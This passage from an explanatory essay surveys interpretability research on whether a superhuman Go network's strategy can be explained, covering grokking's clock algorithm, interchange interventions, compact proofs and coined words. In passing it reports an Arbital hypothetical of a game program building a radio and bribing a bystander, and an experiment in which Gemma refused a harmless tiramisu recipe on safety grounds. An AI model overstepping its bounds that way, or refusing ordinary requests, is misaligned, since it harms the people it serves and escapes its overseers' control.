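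These failures are good evidence against the methods, but weaker evidence that no short description exists. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of any given data, so people could fail to find a short description even where one exists. Lillicrap and Kording say that people may eventually understand such networks, and suggest that researchers also look for a proof that such understanding is impossible. The failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe are also from image and language models, which, unlike a Go network, have to store a great many facts like those about balloons.

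### Gas and temperature

People can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the molecules, as in Hofstadter's car engine. Some neuroscientists hope to get around the problem with a similar middle-level description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading, because the particles of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering. Each brain cell may be unique, and what it does can depend on events as far back as the animal's birth.

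No average over KataGo's weights can capture its strategy, because the strategy depends on which weight is where. Shuffling all the weights at random would leave their average and spread unchanged, but the program would almost certainly lose to a beginner. By contrast, swapping two identical molecules in a gas doesn't change its temperature.

However, a higher-level description does not have to be an average. Hofstadter's dominoes aren't interchangeable either, since rearranging them at random would stop the network from testing for primes. The transistors in a computer aren't interchangeable, and people still describe what computers do in terms of programs. Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest studying trained networks in close analogy with microprocessors. So their reply rules out describing the weights by an average, but leaves open whether their arrangement has a description like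 "it tests for primes".

Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the opposite lesson from complexity. They argue that researchers should start with patterns of activity across many neurons, and use these to detect and change how an AI model behaves, rather than try to explain the model neuron by neuron. Meteorologists likewise predict the weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott harshly criticize mechanistic interpretability, but in recommending this approach they assume that useful higher-level descriptions exist.

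### How well people understand the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that people "undeniably understand" the code that trains a network. Stein and Raidl (2026) dispute part of this in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, arguing that the training process is itself obscure, even to people who have all the code and data. Training can succeed or fail depending on how engineers choose the random starting weights. In one experiment, a network learned its task with one method of choosing them and failed with another that differed in a single parameter. The change to each weight depends on all the others, so it is hard to analyse how any one weight develops. Training can also be very sensitive to the data. In another experiment, researchers altered one training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the network changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images.

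Engineers therefore choose many of the settings by trial and error. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this obscurity is permanent, because the properties that cause it are fundamental to how networks learn. They discuss networks that learn from labelled examples. AlphaZero's training is more complicated, because the network helps to choose the moves in the games it then learns from. People can use the training recipe, but they often can't predict what it will do.

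Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they see the beginnings of a theory, which they call learning mechanics, though they agree that people found today's training methods largely by trial and error. The theory would describe totals and averages, much as the physics of gases does. Researchers can already predict how a network's overall performance improves with more data and computing power. They can also tune the size of the training steps on a small network and reuse the setting on a large one.

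The comparison with gas works better here because these questions are about averages. Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory, learning mechanics, to explain what the parts of a network mean. They leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while they compare learning mechanics to physics. If they are right, people will understand the training recipe much better than they do now, but may still be unable to say why KataGo's network favours the shoulder hit.

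Some of their evidence does concern the finished network. Networks that start from different random weights, and sometimes even networks with different designs and training data, often represent their inputs in similar ways. The similarity tends to increase as networks get larger and better. Simon and colleagues argue that whatever many networks have in common should be simpler to describe than any one of them. In Wolfram's grids, by contrast, each run arrived at a different solution. If strong Go networks also differ from one another inside, Wolfram is probably closer to the truth. But if they are similar, much of what is in their weights is probably about Go rather than the accidents of training, and researchers have something definite to look for.

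Simon and colleagues cite studies of similarity that are mostly about image and language models, and they warn that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. KataGo and AlphaGo chose the same shoulder hit, but two programs can choose the same move for different reasons.

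## The view that explanation comes in parts and for a purpose

Both of these views treat the strategy as one thing, which either has an explanation people can grasp or doesn't. People who take a middle position think an explanation doesn't have to cover the whole strategy. No doctor knows all of medicine, but a doctor can usually explain why a particular patient needs a particular drug. Explanations of a Go network might work the same way.

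### Answers on request

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a standard of this kind in the discussion of Filan's challenge. Another commenter had asked what it could mean to understand an endgame tablebase, a computed table that gives the result of every chess position with only a few pieces left. Christiano replied that this is fairly straightforward if the goal is "lazy", a programming term for a computation that waits until someone needs the result. Nobody then has to hold the program's knowledge in their head, as long as some system can answer any question about it, or people can read any part of a written record of it, however gigantic. A tablebase already meets this standard, because each entry amounts to a sentence such as "this position is a win for White". A million-page explanation of a Go strategy would also meet it if a professional could follow each page.

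However, "White wins" is easy to read but doesn't explain why White wins. KataGo's evaluations already provide answers of this sort. A commenter called Nisan asked for a system that would correctly explain any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it. Someone else added that the explanations of different decisions should fit into a reasonably consistent framework. Otherwise, the system could give a plausible reason for every move but contradict itself from one move to the next.

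A person would also have to know what to ask. Before March 2016, few professionals would have thought to ask AlphaGo about shoulder hits on the fifth line. One person who replied to Nisan suggested that an expert's main contribution would be knowing where to look.

Nisan also proposed a more demanding version, in which people compress the program's knowledge into a roughly year-long training course for professionals. He saw reason for optimism because the course could leave out information in the network that isn't really knowledge, and could use concepts that professionals already have.

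A professional who studied eight hours a day for 300 days of the year, and learned a new principle every ten minutes, would finish with 14,400 principles. That pace is unrealistically fast, and the total is still tiny compared with ten million weights. If the rules of good play are as heavy-tailed as Lillicrap and Kording think, graduates of the course would play better than before but have plenty left to learn. Even if they learned everything the program knows, they might lose to it because, as Filan noted, it can do more computation than a person. Anyone could evaluate the course with a version of Filan's first test, by counting how often its graduates correctly predicted the program's moves.

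### How precise an explanation has to be

A course that leaves things out needs some standard for what it can afford to leave out. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, argues that nobody can interpret a neural network as such, but only at a chosen scale of precision. (The title is a colleague's name for this objection, which Vaintrob kept raising at a conference.)

He describes two silly extremes. At one extreme, someone could claim to have explained Llama, a language model with some 80 billion weights, by listing the words that tend to follow each run of two or three words. On the usual measure of prediction error, such a list accounts for almost all of Llama's improvement over an untrained network. Yet it predicts text worse than GPT-1, a far smaller and older model, because most of the quality comes from the last small reductions in error. At the other extreme, someone could insist on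 explaining every accident of training, including the noise in the data and the effects of the random starting weights.

A good deal of memorised detail falls between these extremes. Vaintrob imagines that part of a language model stores one quotation from Jane Austen-inspired fan fiction about humanoid cat pirates, which helps the model a little because fans have posted the quotation in several places. He thinks a good explanation would mention only that the model stores some quotations like this. A Go network might similarly store thousands of particular corner sequences. An explanation of its general principles can leave them out, but a player trying to beat the network in one of those corners would need to know the relevant sequences.

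Vaintrob also suggests a way to measure precision. Researchers could turn their explanation of a strong language model into a working model and see which earlier, weaker model it matches. They could do the same for Go by writing a program from their explanation of KataGo and playing it against older versions of KataGo. This would turn Filan's second test, which a new program either passes or fails, into a scale. If a version from three years earlier already beat every professional, a program that matched it would show that the explanation had captured most of what makes KataGo superhuman.

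He also proposes degrading the network itself by changing its weights at random while keeping its overall error at a chosen, slightly higher level. Details that take up a lot of information and contribute little should disappear first. Researchers could then check whether their explanation fits what remains. He admits that better measures of precision than prediction error probably exist in many contexts.

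Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect an explanation's precision to its purpose. Guaranteeing that a critical AI system is safe requires a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer a model. A Go teacher would be very happy with a rule that correctly predicted KataGo's choice in 98% of positions, but someone who had to vouch for every move of a game could not rely on it. If the rule's mistakes were independent, it would predict 120 moves without error in only about 9% of games.

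They add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. For example, one rule might be wrong on 10% of moves and lose a tenth of a point with each mistake, while another is wrong on only 1% of moves but loses 20 points each time. Over a hundred moves, the first rule would lose about one point and the second about 20. The second rule is therefore better for predicting the program's moves, but the first is better for playing nearly as well as it does.

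### New words for what machines know

Even a rough explanation needs words, and people may not have the right ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines use different concepts, so people should coin new words for the machine ones. One of their examples is AlphaGo's Move 37. AlphaGo may have relied on a general concept that no Go player had thought of, and they say people have yet to understand it.

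Hewitt and colleagues argue, in part, that a useful word needs the right amount of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be useless, because nobody would need it twice. A word like "thing" applies to everything and tells people very little. Successful words lie in between, as "fork" and "pin" do in chess. A full list of a network's calculations is too detailed, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to be much help in predicting or trusting it. New words also help researchers remember that a pattern in a network may differ from the human idea it resembles. OpenAI once found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, because it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has worked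 out.

Hewitt and colleagues defend new words against the objection that existing ones can describe anything. They accept that a long description may be possible for any concept, but point out that it would be hard to talk about houses if people had to describe one every time. This concession supports those who expect people to understand the winning strategy. If people can describe a machine's concept at length, the concept isn't alien, and a new word for it only shortens explanations that were already possible.

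They tried the idea on a small version of Gemma, Google's publicly available language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and trained its numbers without changing any other weight. Each training example paired a request containing the word with one response to imitate and one to avoid. The word came to mean whatever made the better responses more likely.

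One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The original model's answers were always too short, but with the new word many more were the right length. Another new word was used to request a response unlike the previous one, in a task where Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of succeeding within a hundred tries. The new word greatly increased that chance.

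These two words convey human ideas to the machine. A third was meant to convey one of the machine's ideas to humans. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 requests and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word on its highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and in one answer Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe, citing safety. The difference is small, and the ordinary word "good" might have produced one too. Hewitt and colleagues say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

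Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) show that gap more clearly with a newer Gemma model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, they trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and single-sentence answers. On average, these words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from normal to that of the training examples. When they asked the model for synonyms of the single-sentence word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from about 43 sentences to 16. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models respond to "lack" in a way that no English speaker would have guessed, although people understood it as soon as they saw the results.

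They also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers about two thirds of the time when given this word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. The researchers can now ask for this quality, and combine it with a request for brevity, but they can't learn from the word what the quality consists of. Go players might likewise have a word for whatever lay behind move 37 without understanding it. KataGo takes in boards rather than sentences, so it has no vocabulary to which a word could be added. Researchers would have to find the concept inside the network, name it, and teach people when it applies.

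### The air conditioner

Teaching works only if people can learn what the machine knows. Strong cognitive uncontainability, an idea from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, might seem to rule this out. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't and can use them to make plans that people wouldn't recognise as good. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to this person, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not. They don't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, so they have no reason to think an air conditioner would work.

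Three different difficulties are easy to confuse. People may be unable to foresee a move, unable to recognise it as good when they see it, or unable to understand it however well someone teaches them.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is Arbital's example of a player whose moves people can't foresee. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play at least as well by making them. But a grandmaster may still see the point of a move once it is on the board. The air conditioner is a harder case, because even someone who had the complete plan would not recognise it as a solution. The plan would make sense after some lessons on pressure, temperature and electricity, though, so the example doesn't support the idea that some strategies can't be taught. If anything, it counts slightly against that idea. A chimpanzee in front of an air conditioner would illustrate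 it better. Yudkowsky lists as an open question whether a superintelligent machine could leave people in the chimpanzee's position.

Go also differs from cooling a house because no undiscovered law of nature can change the result. The commentator who thought move 37 was a mistake knew every rule of the game, but not all the consequences of those rules. Not knowing the consequences can stop people from recognising a good move, but they can investigate it by playing on from the position. In the open world, a plan might depend on a fact that nobody has thought to look for.

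Knowing a game's rules isn't enough to predict a player's moves. Arbital points out that a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, but Go is far too large for people to play perfectly. The entry also warns that every computer is part of the real world, so a tic-tac-toe program might turn its circuits into a radio and bribe a bystander to punch its opponent. AlphaZero can only choose among legal moves, so its strategy doesn't raise this problem. People often can't foresee its moves and sometimes fail to recognise good ones, but this doesn't show that they couldn't learn why the moves work.

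### Whether the parts add up

Both sides can say that the middle position supports them. People who expect to understand the winning strategy can argue that if every question about it has an answer people understand, then nothing in it is beyond them. They would add that nobody knowing all the answers at once is no more troubling than nobody having read every book in a library. People who think the weights are the shortest account can reply that they said there was no compact description, and a record too big for anyone to hold in their head doesn't count as one.

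Both are right about this, and to that extent they are arguing about how much the word "explanation" should cover. But the middle position also assumes that people's questions about a network usually have short answers, which could be false. If KataGo chooses one move because 56 tiny advantages outweigh 44 others, with no simpler pattern among them, then the accurate answer to "why this move?" is the whole sum. Christiano's standard allows the complete record to be any length, but each part still has to be readable.

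Short answers might also fail to add up to a strategy. Suppose that KataGo defends a group of stones worth 12 points when the best move elsewhere is worth 10, and someone who asks why is told that the group was weak. Twenty moves later it abandons another weak group, also worth 12 points, because a move elsewhere is worth 15. Both explanations are true, and a good teacher might give either, but they don't settle what KataGo will do when the move elsewhere is worth 13. If it always switches at about the same value, the person can find that value with a few more questions and learn something general about how it plays. If the switching point depends on every other stone on the board, each answer will apply to little more than the position it came from.

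A professional could test which is closer to the truth by asking a long series of questions and predicting each answer before hearing it. If the predictions kept improving until they were reliable even for the moves that surprise professionals, the professional would be coming to understand the strategy through the answers. If they stopped improving well short of that, the professional would have many true explanations but be unable to say why KataGo wins. Those explanations might still be enough to show a player where they went wrong in a particular game.

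## What would count as an explanation of a network's strategy

Even with many explanations of KataGo's moves, we would still have to judge whether they were true and whether together they explained its strategy. The answer depends on which test we use. Filan asked for correct predictions and a rewritten program. Researchers who study the insides of networks use several other tests, and an explanation can pass one and fail another.

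### Right outputs and right steps

The simplest test is whether an account predicts the network's outputs. An account that passes lets people anticipate what the network will do, at least on the kinds of input they tried, but it may still be wrong about how the network works. One program might add 9 and 5 by looking up the answer in a table, and another by counting up 5 from 9. Somebody who thought the table program was counting would still predict all its answers correctly.

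Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of agreement behavioural faithfulness. They also ask for explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the steps in between. A network calculates in stages called layers, each working on the numbers from the one before. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its results for each layer closely match the network's activity there. The counting explanation fails because it reaches 14 through 10, 11, 12 and 13, which the table program never produces. Similarly, the claim that KataGo's network works out which groups of stones are weak before it compares moves would be wrong if nothing in the earlier layers tracked weakness.

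A record of every multiplication in the network would pass this test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the straightforward explanation. They accept it as valid, since it amounts to a proof that this input leads to this output, but they don't consider it good, because it is as long as the calculation itself. An account can therefore match the network's steps accurately without making them easier to understand.

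### Swapping activity between two runs

Researchers can also easily find a step that the network doesn't use. They often look for steps with a probe, a small program trained to read some property off a network's activity. A probe might detect from KataGo's activity that a group is weak, even if this information had no effect on the choice of move. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that doesn't affect the output.

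Their own test is an experiment called an interchange intervention. They explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. To test it, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It gives 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activity of the chosen neurons. If the hypothesis is right, this activity stands for 9.
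3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite the activity of those neurons with the recording.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Other results would point to other explanations. If the neurons stored only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If they stored the whole total, it would be 15, and if they played no part, it would still be 6. With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million possible swaps, which a researcher could try. If every swap gave the predicted output, and a similar experiment located the third number, the simple algorithm would be what Geiger and colleagues call a causal abstraction of the network. This means every change to a step of the algorithm corresponds to a change in the network with the same effect.

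Real networks rarely match so neatly, so researchers report the share of swaps that come out as predicted, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines faithfulness as a matter of degree. The paper also discusses how detailed a cause should be, using a philosopher's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, an explanation of KataGo's shoulder hit that mentioned every stone on the board would be misleading if the network would still play the move with a few distant stones elsewhere.

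Interventions can show that a network uses a piece of information, not only that the information is present. Claims that chess networks represent future moves rest largely on such experiments. Geiger, Lu and colleagues presented their method partly in reply to Lillicrap and Kording, who doubted that a compact account of a complex network was possible. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of new examples right, and interventions showed that it partly followed the same steps as the algorithm that labelled the sentences. An older kind of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

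This is good evidence that a network which generalises well can have a higher-level description. But the researchers already had the algorithm, because they had used it to make the examples. Nobody has an algorithm like that for Go, so somebody has to think of a hypothesis about KataGo before an interchange intervention can check it.

### Shorter than what it explains

The record of every multiplication fails a test of length. In the usual version of this test, the best hypothesis is the one that makes this total smallest:

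L(H) + L(D|H)

Here D is the data to be explained and H is the hypothesis. L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down whatever the hypothesis leaves open or gets wrong.

In addition modulo 113, numbers start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Listing the answers takes about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits in total. The rule "add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" takes about 520 bits as ordinary text and gives every answer correctly. If the rule got 1% of the answers wrong, correcting them would take about 2,600 more bits, but the rule and corrections together would still be far shorter than the list.

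Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use nearly the same formula to make Deutsch's idea of a hard-to-vary explanation exact:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation E gives to the data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. When complexity means length in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, the score is the negative of the total length. Deutsch's standard is then the test of length, applied only between an explanation and slight variations of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers have not yet agreed on a measure of simplicity, and that different measures can rank explanations differently.

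An account that passes has captured some regularity in the data, but the result depends on which data are used. If the data are only the network's outputs, "it adds modulo 113" does extremely well without showing how the network adds. Testing an account of the network's steps requires data that include its internal activity. The formula also doesn't measure how much work it takes to use a hypothesis, so AlphaZero's training code and random seed would pass easily.

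A test based on proofs does measure how much work an explanation saves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that pick out the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are nearly 17 million possible inputs, and the obvious way to prove how often a network is right is to run it on all of them. Someone who understands the network can do much less. Suppose it works by attending most to the largest number and copying it. It might then be enough to check that each number gets more attention than every smaller one and that the network copies each number correctly, about 2,000 checks in total. The real proofs are more complicated, but the principle is similar.

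The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this a promising way to compare explanations because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together, but they say nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks. A proof of accuracy also needs the right answers for comparison, and in most Go positions nobody knows the best move.

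### Adding on a clock

The best-known explanation of a whole network concerns addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on about 30% of the possible sums. At first the network memorised those sums and failed on the rest. Much later, it began to get the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

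Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by turning them into angles. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This is correct because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2.

The network has no angles as such, only their cosines and sines, which give a position on the circle as two coordinates. It combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

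cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and ω is the angle for one step, which is 30 degrees on the clock. For 9 the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1, and for 5 they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

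score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(ωₖ(a + b − c))

Cosine has its maximum value, 1, when the angle is zero. The score is therefore 1 at 2 o'clock, 0.87 at 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 at 8 o'clock, directly opposite 2.

The formula sums over k because the network uses several dials at once, with different step sizes ωₖ = 2πk/113 and strengths αₖ. A single dial with 113 marks, whose hand moves one mark per number, would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which are too close to tell apart reliably. If the hand moves 14 marks per number, the neighbours score only 0.71, but an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. A dial that moves 35 marks gives that same wrong answer −0.99. Only the right answer scores 1 on every dial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers trained on this task use between three and eight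 such step sizes.

The explanation does well on most of the tests. It predicts the answers, and Nanda and colleagues found the wave patterns it requires in the network's weights and activity. When they removed the patterns at the key step sizes, the network failed, but removing the others did no harm. The explanation is also shorter than the weights. The network has more than 200,000 weights and a table of the answers has 12,769 entries, while the formulas and a few step sizes and strengths fit on half a page. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the algorithm "completely understandable", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give it as an example of explanatory faithfulness.

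*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests why training ends up with the general method. Training penalises large weights, as the last term in AlphaZero's formula does, and the general method can give answers as confident as those from memorising, with smaller weights. This gives some reason to expect compact methods in other networks too, although the addition experiments used an unusually strong penalty.

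Later work has found the same method elsewhere. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that generates images uses the same trigonometric identities to add numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks also use the method for modular multiplication. Multiplication had seemed to be an exception because researchers looked for the wrong kind of wave and found every possible frequency instead of a few. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network adds these exponents on a clock, and its activity consists of a few frequencies when researchers put the numbers in order of their exponents.

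The multiplication network had a short description all along, so failing to find one in KataGo's weights is weak evidence that none exists. But in both cases people already knew what the answer should be, and mathematicians had worked out the relevant concepts long before anyone trained the networks. Researchers looking for the principles of good Go don't have that help.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

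Language models also do arithmetic, but one detailed explanation of how they do it is much less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced the arithmetic in several models to a small share of their neurons. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb. For example, one responds when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all answers in that range. Others respond to a range of inputs, or to numbers that leave a certain remainder.

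No single rule gives the answer, but several combined can. Suppose a model has to work out 226 − 68. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. Adding a rule for answers ending in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule for answers between 140 and 160 leaves only 158. Only the 150-to-180 rule comes from the study. In a real model, each rule raises the scores of some answers instead of ruling others out, so the model can give a wrong answer if enough rules raise its score.

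Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules together accounted for most of the models' accuracy. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a problem hurt the model's performance on it much more than switching off the same number of other neurons. So the explanation predicts outputs, refers to real parts of the network and holds up under intervention, though not perfectly. It is much longer than "the model adds the numbers", but that account gets the steps wrong and can't explain any of the mistakes.

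A complete list of such rules would explain any particular answer, right or wrong, because a person could look up which rules applied and add up their effects. That nearly meets Christiano's standard, which requires a readable answer to every question and doesn't require anyone to know all the answers. But the list alone doesn't explain why the model is right so often. For that, somebody has to notice a pattern across the whole list that can be stated in one sentence: the rules about size and the rules about last digits go wrong in different ways, so usually only the right answer satisfies both.

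A list of 100,000 rules for Go would explain KataGo's moves in the same sense. It would also explain why KataGo wins only if some comparably short statement were true of the list as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording's heavy tail is the case in which no such statement is true.

The arithmetic list may not be the full explanation either. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that circles like a clock hand while rising with the size of the number. They propose that the models add by combining two helices, much as Nanda's small network combines angles. Both accounts could be true. A neuron that reads one stretch of a helix would respond to a range of numbers, and one that reads a position on the circle would respond to a last digit. In that case, the rules of thumb would be accurate,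 but the helix would explain them more briefly. The helix account doesn't explain everything these models do, so it's too early to say that it replaces the list.

### When explanations disagree

Networks that do the same task can work differently, so an explanation of one may not apply to another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this for modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Some of their networks added angles, as Nanda's did. Others, with only a small change in design or settings, used the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 9 and 5 on a clock, this point is halfway from the centre to 7 o'clock. Doubling the angle gives 14, which is 2 o'clock. The method works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 9 and 3, because the halfway point is then at the centre and has no direction. Networks that use it need other dials to cover these cases.

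*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a universality hypothesis, on which similar networks that learn from similar data form similar internal mechanisms. If the hypothesis were false, Sawant and Krejčí write, efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed, since every network might have its own procedures. That seems too strong for KataGo, because a person who understood one superhuman network would have explained one winning strategy, even if the next network worked differently. But the hypothesis would matter to anyone who hoped to learn from KataGo's weights how superhuman Go has to work.

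The difference between clock and pizza is also easier to detect than it sounds, since the pizza method's halfway points make the network less confident about numbers that are far apart on a dial, while the clock method's adding of angles doesn't. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. In each, several groups of neurons narrow down the answer, each group on its own dial, and the network picks the number that fits them all. If that is right, networks can share an explanation at one level but need separate ones at the level below. For example, two Go programs might both weigh secure territory against influence but calculate influence differently.

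Two explanations of the same network can also disagree, which is more worrying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two teams studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. Both explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter with a stricter test, compact proofs, but couldn't get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either explanation. They then found structure that both teams had missed, and their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects.

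Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that such conflicts may be unavoidable. They studied circuits, the smallest parts of a network that perform a given task (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). They trained tiny networks on "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. In one network, dozens of different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and there were typically hundreds of ways to read a circuit's neurons as logical steps. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't identify a single explanation either, because several algorithms passed the interchange interventions.

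In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply to such worries by rejecting the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and no one level is the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and that the best one may depend on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think instead that each network has a single implicit explanation, and that it would be a miracle if an account that successfully predicted activity at every layer were not at least approximately true.

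Williams and colleagues are right about compatible explanations, such as those in terms of cells and molecules. But if one account predicts that a swap will produce 12 and another predicts 15, at most one is right, whatever the explanation is for. It would be only a small miracle for a false account to predict correctly in a network with four possible inputs, because it has very few chances to fail. A false account of a Go network could fail on vastly more positions. But a Go network also has many more parts that people could use to build rival accounts, so the results for tiny networks don't settle how many would survive.

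### When the translation does the work

An interchange intervention needs a translation between the network and the algorithm. In the example with three numbers, the researcher assumed that certain neurons stand for the sum of the first two. In practice, a quantity is often spread over many neurons that also carry other quantities, so researchers need more flexible translations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any function, every algorithm for a task matches every network, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

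This is because the translation can do the calculation itself. Imagine a network with random weights that scrambles the inputs 1, 2 and 3 without losing any information. A powerful enough translation could unscramble them and add the first two, so that the network appeared to contain their sum. After a swap, it could write back whatever activity leads to the predicted output. Sutter and colleagues tried something like this on language models with random weights, which couldn't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With flexible translations, every swap still came out as the algorithm predicted.

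With no limit on the translation, somebody could "find" any theory of Go they liked in KataGo. The usual remedy is to permit only simple translations, in particular linear ones, which take weighted sums of the neurons' activity. The random models pass far less easily under that restriction. But the restriction assumes that networks store what they use in a linear form, so researchers would miss any concepts that KataGo's network stores in another way. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without some assumption about how networks represent information.

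Another remedy, suggested by the test of length, is to count the translation as part of the hypothesis. A translation that does the calculating has to contain the calculation, which increases L(H), so an explanation that needs a huge translation would no longer look short. This wouldn't settle exactly how much calculating a translation may do, but it would expose the worst cases. The claim that KataGo uses the concept of a weak group is impressive if one weighted sum of neurons tracks weakness and changing that sum changes the move, but it means very little if the translation is itself a large Go network.

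### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even with a good test for explanations, people still have to find a candidate to test. A network with 300 parts has about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations of parts, too many to check one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that, for many ways of defining the problem, no fast general method can find a smallest circuit unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer would do.

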